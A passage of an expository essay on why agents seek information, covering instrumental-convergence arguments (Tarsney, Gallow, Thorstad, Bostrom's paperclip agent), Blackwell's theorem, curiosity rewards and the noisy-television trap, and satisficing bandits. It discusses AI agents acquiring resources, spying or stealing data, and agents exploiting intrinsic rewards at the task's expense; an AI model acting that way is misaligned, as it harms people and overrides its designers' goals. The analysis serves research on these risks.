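- Proposition 1: A random agent is more likely to choose the larger set than the smaller one. Some goals benefit from the extra lotteries, and no goal suffers from them.
- Proposition 2: If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, a random agent chooses the larger set with probability 1.

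The label sheet satisfies the stronger condition. An agent that wants only tea raises its expected utility from 1/3 to 1 by reading it. An agent that likes everything except soup raises its expected utility from 2/3 to 1. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all three drinks gains from reading it.

A sticker that marks only the tea button satisfies the weaker condition. The agent can now get tea for certain, or press another button and get coffee or soup with equal probability. This helps the agent under most goals, but an agent that values tea exactly halfway between coffee and soup gains nothing, because both choices give it the same expected utility.

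An agent could use a random digit from the static to decide which button to press, but it could already press buttons at random. The static therefore adds no new lotteries, so it is useless to any agent that cares only about drinks, whichever drinks it likes. This is a stronger result than in the route example, where the coin flips were worthless for one objective.

The propositions cover information in general because an agent can always ignore free data, so such data never removes a lottery from the set and often adds some. Tarsney counts improvements in reasoning as a kind of information-gathering, since they let an agent learn more from the evidence it already has. Money, energy and computing power plausibly widen the set in every direction, as Proposition 2 requires. Tarsney calls this link a little more tenuous because it assumes that such resources help with any goal.

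### Why goals are needed to rank data

These results compare having data with not having it, but an agent often has to choose between datasets. Suppose the agent can consult one of two guides to the machine. When the agent names a drink, guide 1 points to a button that definitely does not make that drink. Guide 2 points to the right button 60% of the time and to a random wrong button otherwise.

An easy-going agent that dislikes only soup should choose guide 1. If it names soup and presses the button the guide points to, it is certain to get a drink it likes. With guide 2, its chance is at most 80%. A picky agent that wants only tea should choose guide 2, which gives it a 60% chance of tea, compared with 50% from guide 1. This is the better choice even though guide 2 is less informative, providing 0.214 bits about the wiring compared with 0.585 from guide 1.

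Whether a random agent is more likely to choose guide 1 or guide 2 therefore depends on whether most agents are picky or easy-going, which the assumptions above don't specify. Tarsney uses lotteries with these same probabilities, extended to any number of outcomes, to prove in Proposition 5 that no convergent goal ranks every pair of situations. Any complete ranking is wrong for some way of drawing the goals. Predicting what an agent will choose in such cases requires knowing something about where its goals come from.

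Tarsney observes that nearly every agent would be tempted by the power to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Agents in a crowded world with no prospect of such power face more trade-offs, and convergence is less useful for predicting what they will do.

### Useful for many goals, but at what price?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent, but rejects much of Bostrom's list. Gallow thinks the odds are no better than even that an agent with randomly chosen desires would make choices that promote its own cognitive enhancement or acquisition of resources. The dispute depends partly on which choices are modeled. Information helps an agent only if the agent still has a decision to make, and Tarsney's framework includes later decisions.

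Gallow also objects that the thesis can become trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is obviously useful, a result Gallow calls "uninteresting" in a passage Tarsney quotes. Tarsney agrees that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary, but gives two reasons to care about them. First, the propositions imply that agents may accept sacrifices or risks to improve their position. Where Proposition 2 applies, an agent with almost any goal would accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome. Second, the propositions cover survival, information and resources with a single argument.

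For information, the charge of triviality is partly right, since useful data is useful by definition. But the drinks machine example shows that some data, such as the label sheet, is useful to agents with nearly any preference, while static is useful to none of them, and neither fact follows from the meaning of "useful". The bigger weakness, which Tarsney concedes, is that the propositions rarely apply exactly, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney compares the propositions with Good's theorem, which is still instructive even though information is almost never free.

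Thorstad (2026) raises a different objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The fact that something would help many agents achieve their goals does not show that they will pursue it, let alone that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Bostrom's formulation moves from usefulness to likely pursuit in a single sentence. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but that this is no reason to expect a bank robbery, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

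The same reasoning applies to data, but an agent will give up at most what the data is worth to it, measured by its own utility function. Suppose the label sheet, worth 2/3 to an agent that wants only tea, is in a locked office. An agent that also cares about the owner, and would therefore lose 0.8 in utility by breaking in, will leave the sheet where it is. Omohundro's chess robot would be held back only by practical drawbacks, such as the risk of capture or the time lost from playing, because its utility function gives weight only to chess. Whether an agent would spy or steal to get data therefore depends on what else it cares about, not only on how useful the data is.

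Thorstad also doubts that random goals reveal much about the agents people build. Thorstad objects to a 2021 theorem in which Alexander Turner and colleagues swap rewards between the states of a simple world and find that most of the resulting goals favour keeping options open over shutting down. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent can, for example, count sheep. By the same method, most agents would then prefer to count sheep. Thorstad concludes that counting goals this way is a poor guide to behaviour, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them.

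Tarsney's first two propositions avoid the sheep problem because they compare a set of lotteries with a larger set that contains it, which doesn't require swapping outcomes and counting the results. The broader doubt still applies to them. Tarsney does not claim that real AI agents will have random goals, and notes that an agent with a strong enough aversion to some kind of action might refuse it even when it would serve the agent's other goals.

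### When one dataset is better for every goal

The statistician David Blackwell found the exact condition under which one dataset beats another whatever the agent wants. According to Blackwell's theorem, dataset Y is at least as good as dataset Z for every objective if and only if Z is a garbled copy of Y. That means someone who had only Y could produce Z from it, by deleting details or adding noise, without taking another look at the world. In symbols, there must be a garbling rule λ such that

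P(z | s) = Σ over y of λ(z | y) P(y | s)

for every state s of the world. The rule λ may depend on y but not on s.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If Z is a garbled copy of Y, an agent that has Y can do the garbling itself and then act exactly as it would have acted with Z, so it never does worse with Y (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017, *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*). The converse is harder to prove. It says that if Z is not a garbled copy of Y, then Z is strictly better for some objective. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013) shows that this holds even when the probabilities of the states are fixed and only the objective varies, as long as every state is possible.

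Anyone with the full label sheet could make the tea sticker by tearing off the other two labels. The tea sticker is thus a garbled copy of the sheet, so the sheet is at least as good for every objective. But nobody could turn a tea sticker into a coffee sticker, or the reverse, so neither is better for every objective. An agent that loves tea and dislikes the other two drinks equally should take the tea sticker, while one that loves coffee and dislikes the other two equally should take the coffee sticker.

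In most pairs of datasets, each contains facts that nobody could work out from the other, so which one an agent would seek depends on its goal. For example, some agents would want a street map and others a medical textbook.

### More information, less use

If Z is a garbled copy of Y, it cannot provide more bits about the state than Y does. But a dataset that provides fewer bits is not always a garbled copy of the other, and it can be the more useful one, as with the train doors and the strike. Rauh and colleagues give an example with two signals about the same unknown, told here as a story about a broken pump.

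The pump is beyond repair with probability 3/8, has a worn seal with probability 3/8 and has a blown fuse with probability 1/4. A mechanic has time to replace either the seal or the fuse, and earns 1 point if this fixes the pump. Without any data, replacing the seal is the better choice, with an expected payoff of 3/8. The mechanic can first run one of two tests, each of which reads "low" half the time and "high" half the time:

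| Result | Beyond repair | Worn seal | Blown fuse | Best choice | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1: low | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Seal | 1/2 |
| Test 1: high | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Fuse | 1/2 |
| Test 2: low | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | Seal | 1/4 |
| Test 2: high | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Either | 1/2 |

The mechanic starts with 1.561 bits of uncertainty about the fault. After test 1, 1 bit remains if the result is low and 1.5 bits if it is high, so the information gain is 0.311 bits. After test 2, either 0.811 bits or 1 bit remains, so the gain is 0.656 bits. (Rauh and colleagues print 0.415 instead of 0.811, but their own table of joint probabilities gives 0.811.)

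Test 2 provides more than twice as much information about the fault as Test 1, but it is worthless to the mechanic. With Test 2, the mechanic's average payoff is half of 1/4 plus half of 1/2, or 3/8, the same as with no test. Test 1 raises the average payoff to 1/2, so it is worth 1/8 of a point.

The two tests are equally good at detecting a blown fuse. Both read "high" every time the fuse has blown and a third of the time when it hasn't. Test 2's false alarms all occur on pumps with a worn seal, which the mechanic could have fixed, while half of test 1's occur on pumps that are beyond repair, where choosing the wrong part makes no difference. Much of test 2's extra information is about which pumps are beyond repair, and a mechanic who earns nothing from those pumps cannot use it.

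Test 2 could help a scrap dealer who earns 1 point for correctly judging whether the pump is beyond repair. Without data, the dealer does best to guess that it can be fixed, and is right 5/8 of the time. Test 1 leaves this figure unchanged, because no result makes the opposite guess better. Test 2 raises it to 7/8, so it is worth 1/4 point on average to the dealer, although it is worthless to the mechanic, who benefits only from Test 1.

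Either agent would accept both tests if the tests were free. Each test is a garbled copy of the pair, so the pair is at least as good as either test alone for every objective. With both results, the mechanic's payoff rises to 5/8, so test 2 becomes worth 1/8 once the mechanic has test 1. But if an agent can have only one test, an observer who doesn't know its goal cannot predict which one it will choose.

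So agents with different goals would tend to want information, but mostly not the same datasets. The most likely exceptions are data about things that nearly every plan relies on. Whatever its final goal, an agent that needs to survive and keep working has reason to know about its power supply, threats to it, and the agent's own design. In the talk, Omohundro argued that virtually every system would want to study itself closely before changing its software, because a careless change could alter its goals and make it act against its present ones from then on.

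### Broad data as a hedge

An agent can be uncertain about its own future needs, even when its objective is fixed. Suppose an agent operates the drinks machine as a waiter, and its objective is to bring each customer the right drink. It has to choose its data before it hears the order. If the customer will order tea with probability q, and coffee or soup otherwise, then a tea sticker lets the waiter serve the right drink with probability

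q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

With the full label sheet, the agent always serves the right drink, so the extra labels are worth (1 − q)/2. This is 1/3 if all three orders are equally likely, 0.05 if the customer orders tea nine times out of ten, and zero if the customer always orders tea.

Broad data therefore prepares the agent for tasks it cannot predict. Its value depends on how varied those tasks may be and on what the agent can find out later. If the waiter could hear the order before picking one sticker, it would always serve the right drink and would not need the full sheet. An agent has most reason to collect widely when it does not know what it will have to do and the data will be hard or impossible to get by the time it finds out.

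A large collection takes up storage and is harder to search, so an agent that expects to need either of two datasets might look for the smallest one that could replace both. Keeping both always works but may include more data than necessary. A smallest replacement always exists when the world has only two possible states, but Bertschinger and Rauh prove that with more than two states, there may not be a single smallest one.

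### When data is worth paying or competing for

Data becomes a resource when an agent would give up something else to get it. Agents with lasting goals in a changing world have reason to want sources of data as well as data, because a dataset can go out of date. Suppose an engineer rewires the drinks machine every night. Yesterday's label sheet is then useless, but a sensor that reads the wiring is worth up to 2/3 of a point every day to an agent that wants only tea. If the wiring never changes, the agent needs only one reading, and the sensor is worthless after that.

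Computing power can substitute for new data. A label sheet in code, for example, is valuable only to an agent that can decipher it. Good similarly counted consulting one's own records as another observation, worth making if it takes negligible resources. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a rational system should shift resources among its parts, including processors, memory and sense organs, until a little more would do equal good in any of them. An agent with more data than it can analyse should therefore add processors instead of sensors.

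Agents that seek the same data need not compete for it, because data is easy to copy. Two agents can read the same label sheet without either losing anything. Tarsney makes the same point about power with the example of friends ordering a pizza. If each of them would give in to anyone who suggested a topping, then each has complete power over the order, and nobody's power reduces anyone else's. They come into conflict when they want different things and will not defer to each other.

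Agents have reason to compete over data in two main situations. The first is when the means of getting or using data are scarce. Only one team can point a telescope at a time, a processor busy with one agent's data cannot analyse another's, and the owner of a private archive may admit only one agent. Access to people, who can provide data about much besides themselves, could also be scarce. The second is when knowledge is worth more if others don't have it. The car seller's inspection was worth 1.75 as a secret and less than nothing once the buyer knew about it, so a seller would pay to hide it.

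An agent with a modest goal could also keep gathering data indefinitely. In Bostrom's example, an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it still isn't fully certain that it has succeeded, so it counts them again and checks them against the specification. With more resources, it could run more tests, each making it slightly more certain. If it is already 99.9% sure, the expected result has a surprisal of only about 0.0014 bits, and less as its confidence grows. The checks still have some value because the agent could fix any mistake they revealed. It would therefore keep testing, and acquiring resources for more tests, until some other action had a higher expected utility.

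## The noisy television: agents rewarded for surprise and agents rewarded for reaching a goal

Unlike an ideal agent, a trained agent usually cannot calculate what a piece of data is worth to it, so designers often reward it for something easier to measure, such as surprise. The main experiments on this come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Nobody tells the agent which actions were right, so it can improve only after it has come across some reward.

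This works well in a game where the score changes every few seconds, but badly when rewards are sparse. An agent that gets a point for reaching the exit of a large maze, and nothing before then, may never reach the exit by trial and error, which leaves it with nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add an intrinsic reward for finding something new along the way:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

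The designer chooses β, which sets how much the second part counts. The task is only part of the objective for an agent trained on this sum. If β is large enough, the agent can earn a high total while neglecting the task.

### Paying an agent to be surprised

The simplest reward of this kind is prediction-error curiosity. The agent has a model that predicts what it will observe next, and the worse the prediction turns out, the more the agent earns. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, wrote this reward as a surprisal:

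intrinsic reward = −log p(x′ | x, a)

Here x is the current observation, a is the action, x′ is the next observation, and p is the probability that the agent's model gave to x′. In practice, they used the squared error of the prediction, which ranks outcomes the same way if the model's probabilities follow a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction. They also got better results when the agent predicted a compact summary of the screen instead of every pixel, probably because small, irrelevant details can dominate the pixel error.

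The model keeps learning as the agent plays, so a corridor that the agent has walked down many times becomes predictable and stops producing reward. The agent then has to go somewhere else to get more.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on a curiosity reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents got no reward for points and no signal that a game had ended, but many learned to score anyway. Curious agents outscored randomly acting ones in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the researchers summarised the screen. In Super Mario Bros., one discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

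The agents scored points as a by-product of seeking surprise. In Breakout, for example, a player scores by knocking bricks out of a wall. The pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as more go missing, so a curious agent keeps hitting them. It also avoids losing its last life, because that would reset the game to the full wall, which the agent has seen many times.

In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity usually works because designers build games so that players meet new things as they progress. In such games, surprising data and useful data are often the same.

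### The television in the maze

Surprise and usefulness come apart when the environment contains randomness. Suppose an action has random results, with true probabilities p(x′), and the agent's model gives them probabilities q(x′). The average reward for taking the action is then

−Σ p(x′) log q(x′) = H(p) + Σ p(x′) log [p(x′)/q(x′)]

The first term is the entropy of the result, which learning does not change. The second term, the reducible part, is never negative and shrinks to zero as the model learns the true probabilities. An agent with a perfect model therefore still earns an average reward of H(p) each time it takes the action.

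A television has a button that switches to one of eight channels at random. An agent rewarded for surprise that wrongly expects channel 1 half the time, and the other seven equally often, receives 3.46 bits per press on average. Once it has learned that all eight channels are equally likely, it still receives 3 bits. If an unexplored corridor gives 10 bits on the first visit and almost nothing by the tenth, the agent would soon get more reward from the button than from any corridor it knows.

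Burda and colleagues had not noticed this problem in the games, so they built an environment to test it. An agent started in the room farthest from the goal in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

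The researchers then added a television to the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, but with enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The agents also had a task reward, so once they found the goal, they had a reason to leave the television.

Predictable events can also cause this problem if they look random to the agent. Burda and colleagues point out that this can happen when the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too simple or the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

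### Repairs that ignore noise

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction-error curiosity in 1991 and published a remedy for its weakness the same year. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the two rewards in a common notation, where e is the distance between a prediction and what happened:

prediction error = e(before)

learning progress = e(before) − e(after)

"Before" and "after" refer to the agent's model before and after one training step on the new observation. The agent gets little reward from television static or familiar places because its prediction error hardly changes, as with Schmidhuber's white noise and dark room. It gets the most reward from things it cannot yet predict but is learning to predict.

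This reward is hard to measure accurately because a single observation gives only a rough estimate of how much the model has improved. The formula also measures improvement on the same observation the model has just trained on, so even static can appear to yield a little progress.

Another approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to predict both the next observation and how much error chance was likely to cause in that prediction. The agent's reward is the squared error minus the predicted noise. If the predicted noise at the television is about as large as the squared error, the agent gets almost no reward.

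The first test used pairs of handwritten digits. Each 0 was followed by a copy of itself, and each 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The plain prediction-error reward stayed much higher for the random pairs, while the corrected reward became the same for both. The next test used grid worlds of four or six rooms. Without a television, agents explored about equally well with either reward. When they could operate a television, only agents with the corrected reward explored much of the environment.

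Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and other colleagues also introduced in 2018, measures novelty without predicting the next observation. It feeds the current observation to a neural network with fixed, random settings and trains a second network to copy the output. The copy is poor for unfamiliar observations and improves with repetition, so its error is a rough measure of novelty. An agent using RND soon stops earning reward from a television that shuffles a few familiar pictures, but it keeps earning reward if the pictures are always new.

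*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) returns to learning progress with a method called learning-progress monitoring. One network predicts the next observation. A second network estimates the average error the first would have made before its latest update. The reward is this estimate minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. Using an average instead of a single old error makes the measure steadier.

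Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, this reward is zero exactly when the data gives no information about the settings of the agent's model. When the information gain is positive, the reward is at least proportional to it. The reward therefore approximates Lindley's measure, where the unknown quantity is the agent's own model of its surroundings.

In one test, an agent drove a car around a valley and had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. With one form of prediction-error curiosity, the agent covered 91% of the possible positions and speeds without the extra control and only 13% with it. With learning-progress monitoring, coverage fell from 77% to 67%. That 67% was the highest coverage of the seven methods when the control was available, although four of the others did better without it.

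### A grid with one random half

Curiosity-Critic, the method that Bhaskara and Wang propose, starts from the total improvement in the agent's predictions over everything it has experienced. When one adds up the improvements from every training step, the intermediate errors cancel. Each experience contributes its error when the agent met it minus the error that will remain at the end of training. The agent doesn't know that final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it:

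intrinsic reward = e(before) − critic's estimate of the error that will remain

Schmidhuber's rewards are special cases of this formula. Rewarding prediction error sets the estimate of the remaining error to zero, and rewarding learning progress sets it to the error after one more training step.

The method also corrects some of its own mistakes. If the critic underestimates the noise at the television, the agent keeps getting reward there and keeps going back. Each visit gives the critic another training example, until its estimate is right and the reward disappears.

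The test of the method uses a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each of which shows the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell always shows the same picture. In the other half, every visit produces a new random picture. The agent starts on the random side of the boundary. A model that predicts a value halfway between black and white for every pixel has an error of 7.07 in both halves, so they look equally difficult at first. With training, the error can fall to zero in the fixed half but never below 7.07 in the random half.

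After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's average error on the fixed half, over five runs:

| What the agent earned rewards for | Error on the fixed half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error (1991) | 7.11 |
| Novelty of the picture (RND) | 6.84 |
| Cells it had rarely visited | 5.59 |
| Learning progress (1991) | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Novelty of the location (RND) | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
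| Curiosity-Critic, told the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error moved into the random half within a few thousand steps and stayed there. Its final error of 7.11 is about what a model would get without learning anything about the fixed half. The two RND agents differed only in whether they fed pictures or locations to their networks. Only the agent that used pictures got stuck with noise, because every random picture is new.

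Four of the five older rewards did worse than no reward. Random movement works unusually well in this grid because there are no walls and a wandering agent often drifts into the fixed half. The Curiosity-Critic agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the fixed half, compared with 43% for the random agent. By step 400, the critic's estimates for the random half were within 5% of the true noise level, so the agent had learned early what to avoid.

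### Learnable data of no use

This grid gives the agent no goal to reach. The agent can learn the fixed pictures, but they do not help it do anything, and the test measured only how well it had learned them. An agent with a task might not have good reason to study them, unlike an agent whose only goal was knowledge.

Plain curiosity rewards an agent for finding surprising data, and the repaired versions reward it roughly for how much the data teaches it. Neither reward depends on whether the data helps the agent reach its goal. In the route choice, an agent rewarded for surprise would take the coin flips and one rewarded for learning about its surroundings would take the insect survey, so neither would choose the bridge report.

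If the television showed an endless series of nature documentaries instead of static, the effect would be the same. Each documentary would contain patterns for the agent to learn, so an agent with a better measure of learning would watch more reliably.

### An agent with nothing but a goal

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies Single-Goal Contrastive Reinforcement Learning (SGCRL), an algorithm in which the designer gives the agent one target state to reach. The agent gets no points, no intermediate goals and no bonus for novelty, so any exploration has to come from pursuing the goal.

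Such an agent gets no feedback until it first reaches the goal, so the puzzle is how it explores at all. SGCRL learns a list of numbers, or vector, for each state and for each action in each state. Training makes an action's vector more like those of the states that followed it and less like those of unrelated states. The agent then favours actions whose vectors resemble the goal's.

At the start of training, all the vectors are nearly the same, so every state looks like the goal. As the agent moves around, the algorithm has to tell the visited states apart. What their vectors all share with the goal's vector doesn't help with this, so training gradually removes it. The visited states stop looking like the goal while unvisited ones still do, so the agent heads for the unvisited ones. When it reaches the goal, training moves the vectors of states on the successful path towards the goal's vector,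 and the agent starts to follow that path.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested this account by changing the vectors. When they gave a patch of one room the same vector as the goal, the agent was strongly drawn to the patch and often detoured through it even on trips that reached the real goal. When they gave a room the opposite vector, the agent avoided it and found other routes. In another test, the goal did not exist, and the agent eventually covered the whole maze. By then no place looked more like the goal than any other, and the agent wandered at random.

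The television experiment used a maze of four rooms on an 11 by 11 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In one of the other rooms, the agent's observations included an extra number that changed at random at every step. The experiment compared SGCRL with an agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm. The PPO agent earned a reward for reaching the goal, weighted by 2, and an RND novelty bonus, weighted by 1.

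Without the noise, SGCRL reached the goal 98% of the time and PPO with RND 90%. The noise reduced these success rates by similar amounts, about 8% and 11%, but the agents' behaviour differed much more. PPO with RND, the novelty agent, spent two to four times as long in the television room and kept going back even after it had found the goal.

The researchers also divided the environment into cells and counted how many each agent visited. Without noise, the maze has 121 cells, of which SGCRL visited 90% and the novelty agent 82%. The random number adds another 250 cells, because the same spot counts as a different cell when the number changes. Of these 371 cells, SGCRL visited 36% and the novelty agent 91%, so more than 200 of the cells the novelty agent visited existed only because of the noise.

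The coverage figures are less dramatic than they look. An agent that stands still in the television room visits new cells as the number changes, so coverage there is largely another measure of how long the agent stayed.

### How far one small maze can carry the conclusion

SGCRL behaves as if exploration were a means to an end. It searches widely until it knows how to reach the goal, then settles on a route. The novelty agent keeps looking at the television because looking is part of what it is trained to do.

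But SGCRL goes to places that look like the goal and learns about the maze as a result, without calculating the value of information. The detours to the decoy patch show that it will go to such places even when it has a way to reach the real goal. Its behaviour is therefore evidence that a goal can produce exploration without a bonus, but not that the agent chooses data for its usefulness.

SGCRL and PPO also differ in ways other than the novelty bonus. They learn differently, and SGCRL starts with a vector for the goal that it can compare with everything else. The bonus probably explains most of the extra time at the television, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the effects of these other differences. A cleaner test would train the same algorithm with and without the bonus.

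Burda and colleagues ran that test in their nine-room maze, where the agent without a bonus never found the goal. So a trained agent that has only a goal may not look for the data it needs. SGCRL explores because of how it represents places it hasn't seen, and a different algorithm with the same goal may not explore at all.

A second experiment shows that SGCRL still explores some irrelevant parts of its environment. Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the noise with a third dimension that the agent could move through freely. The start and the goal were on the same level, so the agent never needed to leave it. SGCRL visited about 40% of the 1,331 cells and the novelty agent about 65%. Only 121 cells were on the level of the goal, so SGCRL visited at least 400 that it did not need.

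Both experiments used a maze that is tiny by current standards, with at least five runs each and only one rival method. They make it plausible that a goal-only agent wastes less time on noise, but they do not show how large the difference would be in a richer environment.

### When surprise stands in for usefulness

Surprise was clearly useful in the nine-room maze. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, explain why by treating an agent's situation as both where it is and what it has learned. They define the value of its information as the reward it can expect from its current position, given what it has learned, minus the reward it could expect from the same position with its initial beliefs. Searching an empty part of a maze adds to this value because it leaves less to search, while hours of watching static add nothing.

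Many common learning algorithms do not account for this value. Lidayan and colleagues model them as choosing the plan that looks best under their current beliefs, as if they could not change it after new observations. Such an agent calculates only the right-hand term of Howard's formula, the value of the best choice made without the data.

Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed and could explore a nearby bush. Suppose, with simplified numbers, that it has 100 days to feed and can move without losing time. The weed provides 2 points of food a day. There is a 10% chance that the bush provides 10 points a day, and otherwise it provides nothing.

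If the caterpillar had to commit to one plant, it could expect 200 points from the weed and 100 from the bush, so it would stay on the weed. But it can spend one day on the bush and then choose. It earns 1 point on average that day, and over the remaining 99 days it earns 990 points if the bush is good or 198 if it goes back to the weed. The expected total is 1 + 0.1 × 990 + 0.9 × 198 = 278.2 points, which is 78.2 more than it would get by staying on the weed.

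An algorithm that assumes it must stick to its plan compares only 200 points with 100. A bonus of more than 100 points for visiting somewhere new would correct the mistake, even if the designer knows nothing about bushes. A novelty bonus can therefore substitute for value of information when neither the agent nor its designer yet knows what will matter.

The same bonus would also send the caterpillar to a bare rock, and it would lose a day's food. Whether the bonus helps overall depends on how many new places are like the bush and how many are like the rock.

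Lidayan and colleagues explain how this condition applies to different kinds of reward. Prediction error works well when the environment has little randomness and most of its information is relevant to the task. Novelty measures such as RND are less sensitive to randomness, but they fail when new states are not worth exploring, as with a television that has infinitely many channels. Information gain works when everything about the environment is useful to know, but it distracts the agent when there is a lot to learn that is irrelevant to its task.

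Video games seem to meet the first condition fairly well. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) recorded seven kinds of agent playing three Atari games, and five of those kinds playing Minecraft. In these recordings, more than 80% of the combinations of screen and action led to only one next screen. Across the 26 pairings of agent and game, the task reward correlated with the variety of screens the agent saw (0.54) and with its information gain (0.49).

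With a correlation of 0.54, novelty accounted for about 29% of the variation in task reward. This may overstate the relationship, because the sample included agents that did nothing and came last on every measure. In the Atari games, agents with both a task reward and an exploration bonus scored highest. In Minecraft, where the task was to collect wood, an RND agent with no task reward did best.

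Bonuses can matter most in games where points are very rare. In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring, and most agents with intrinsic rewards still get nothing. Hou and colleagues report that agents using learning-progress monitoring earned a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while those using RND needed at least 40 million. In a preliminary test on five Atari games with sparse rewards, Burda and colleagues found that adding curiosity to the task reward improved the score in four.

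Designers can also limit the harm from a bad bonus. Lidayan and colleagues recommend paying the agent for changes in a running measure φ of how much it has explored or learned:

bonus = γφ(new) − φ(old)

Here γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less. In the sum of discounted bonuses over an episode, the intermediate values of φ cancel, so the agent gains nothing from going round in circles. If φ can only rise and has an upper limit, it must eventually level off, and the bonus then hardly depends on what the agent does. They prove that by then the best behaviour under the combined reward is almost the best for the task.

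In a test of this with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, φ was the number of different levers tried. The agent tried more levers than it would have without a bonus, then settled on the rewarding one. Another agent, which received a bonus for the variety of its latest pulls, also found the right lever but kept pulling others. This raised its total reward, including the bonus, but lowered its real reward.

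A similar change would help with the television. The designer could reward the agent for improving on its best accuracy so far on a fixed set of test cases, rather than for its latest prediction error. Watching static cannot raise that accuracy forever. However, this guarantee covers only the agent's eventual behaviour. If the test cases include beetles, the agent may still spend much of its training learning about them.

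## A learning agent that decides what not to learn

A curiosity bonus can keep an agent studying beetles long after it knows enough to do its job. Other researchers ask how much an agent can leave unlearned and still do its job well. They mostly study this in bandit problems, named after the slot machines called "one-armed bandits". The agent repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, whose average payoffs it does not know, and after each choice it sees one payoff from the arm it picked. Regret is the reward the agent forgoes by not always choosing the best arm.

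A popular method, Thompson sampling, dates from 1933. The agent keeps probabilities for how good each arm might be. On each turn, it draws one possible world at random from those probabilities and picks the arm that would be best in that world. If it believes an arm has a 20% chance of being the best, it picks that arm 20% of the time. As data comes in, the same arm is best in more and more of the draws, and the agent settles on it.

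### When the best option is not worth finding

*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) shows that Thompson sampling works badly when there are many good options. In a restaurant version of the paper's example, an agent will eat 100 lunches in a city with 1,000 restaurants. A given restaurant gives the agent the same number of points on every visit, and the agent thinks that number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

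After the agent has tried 50 restaurants, there is only a 5% chance that the best one is among them. With Thompson sampling, it therefore tries a new restaurant on about 95 of the 100 days and earns about 52 points. If it instead stops exploring once it finds a restaurant worth at least 0.9 and eats there from then on, it needs ten tries on average to find one and earns about 90.5 points.

Even with 10,000 lunches, an agent would earn more by settling for a very good restaurant than by searching for the best one. It would earn about 9,900 points if it settled for the first restaurant worth at least 0.99, but about 9,491 if it tried all 1,000 and then kept going to the best.

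Russo and Van Roy call this satisficing, a term they take from the economist Herbert Simon. Satisficing also requires much less information. Identifying the best of 1,000 restaurants takes about 10 bits, while identifying the first one worth at least 0.9 takes 4.7. With a million restaurants, identifying the best takes about 20 bits, while identifying the first one worth at least 0.9 still takes 4.7.

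An agent that leaves most of the world unlearned can therefore be optimal, or very close to it. Russo and Van Roy consider a problem with infinitely many arms and an agent that gives later payoffs less weight. If each payoff counts for 1% less than the one before, Thompson sampling has a total regret of 50, and satisficing has at most 10. They also prove a matching lower limit on the regret of any algorithm. In the restaurant example, an ideal agent would lower its cut-off as its last lunch approached, but would still leave most of the restaurants untried.

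### How many bits a good decision needs

A learning target is whatever an agent sets out to learn about its environment. In the restaurant example, the designer chose the target by setting the cut-off at 0.9. In *Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) describe an agent that chooses its own target by weighing the bits it would have to acquire against the reward it would lose.

They use rate-distortion theory, Shannon's mathematics for compressing a message when the receiver can tolerate some errors. The rate is the number of bits sent, and the distortion is the average error. Russo and Van Roy had already adapted this to decisions by replacing the message with the environment W and the receiver's copy with a target action Ã. The distortion is then the expected regret:

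R(D) = the smallest I(W; Ã) for which E[r(A*) − r(Ã)] ≤ D

Here r is the average reward of an action, and A* is the best action in the true environment. R(D) is the least information about the environment that lets an agent choose actions with an average loss of at most D.

The driver choosing between the bridge and the long route would need 20.47 bits to learn both the state of the bridge and the 20 insect facts. Always choosing the better route takes only 0.469 bits, all about the bridge, so R(0) = 0.469. A driver who accepts an average loss of 0.3 points needs 0.175 bits. At 0.6 points, the driver needs none, because always taking the short route loses that much on average.

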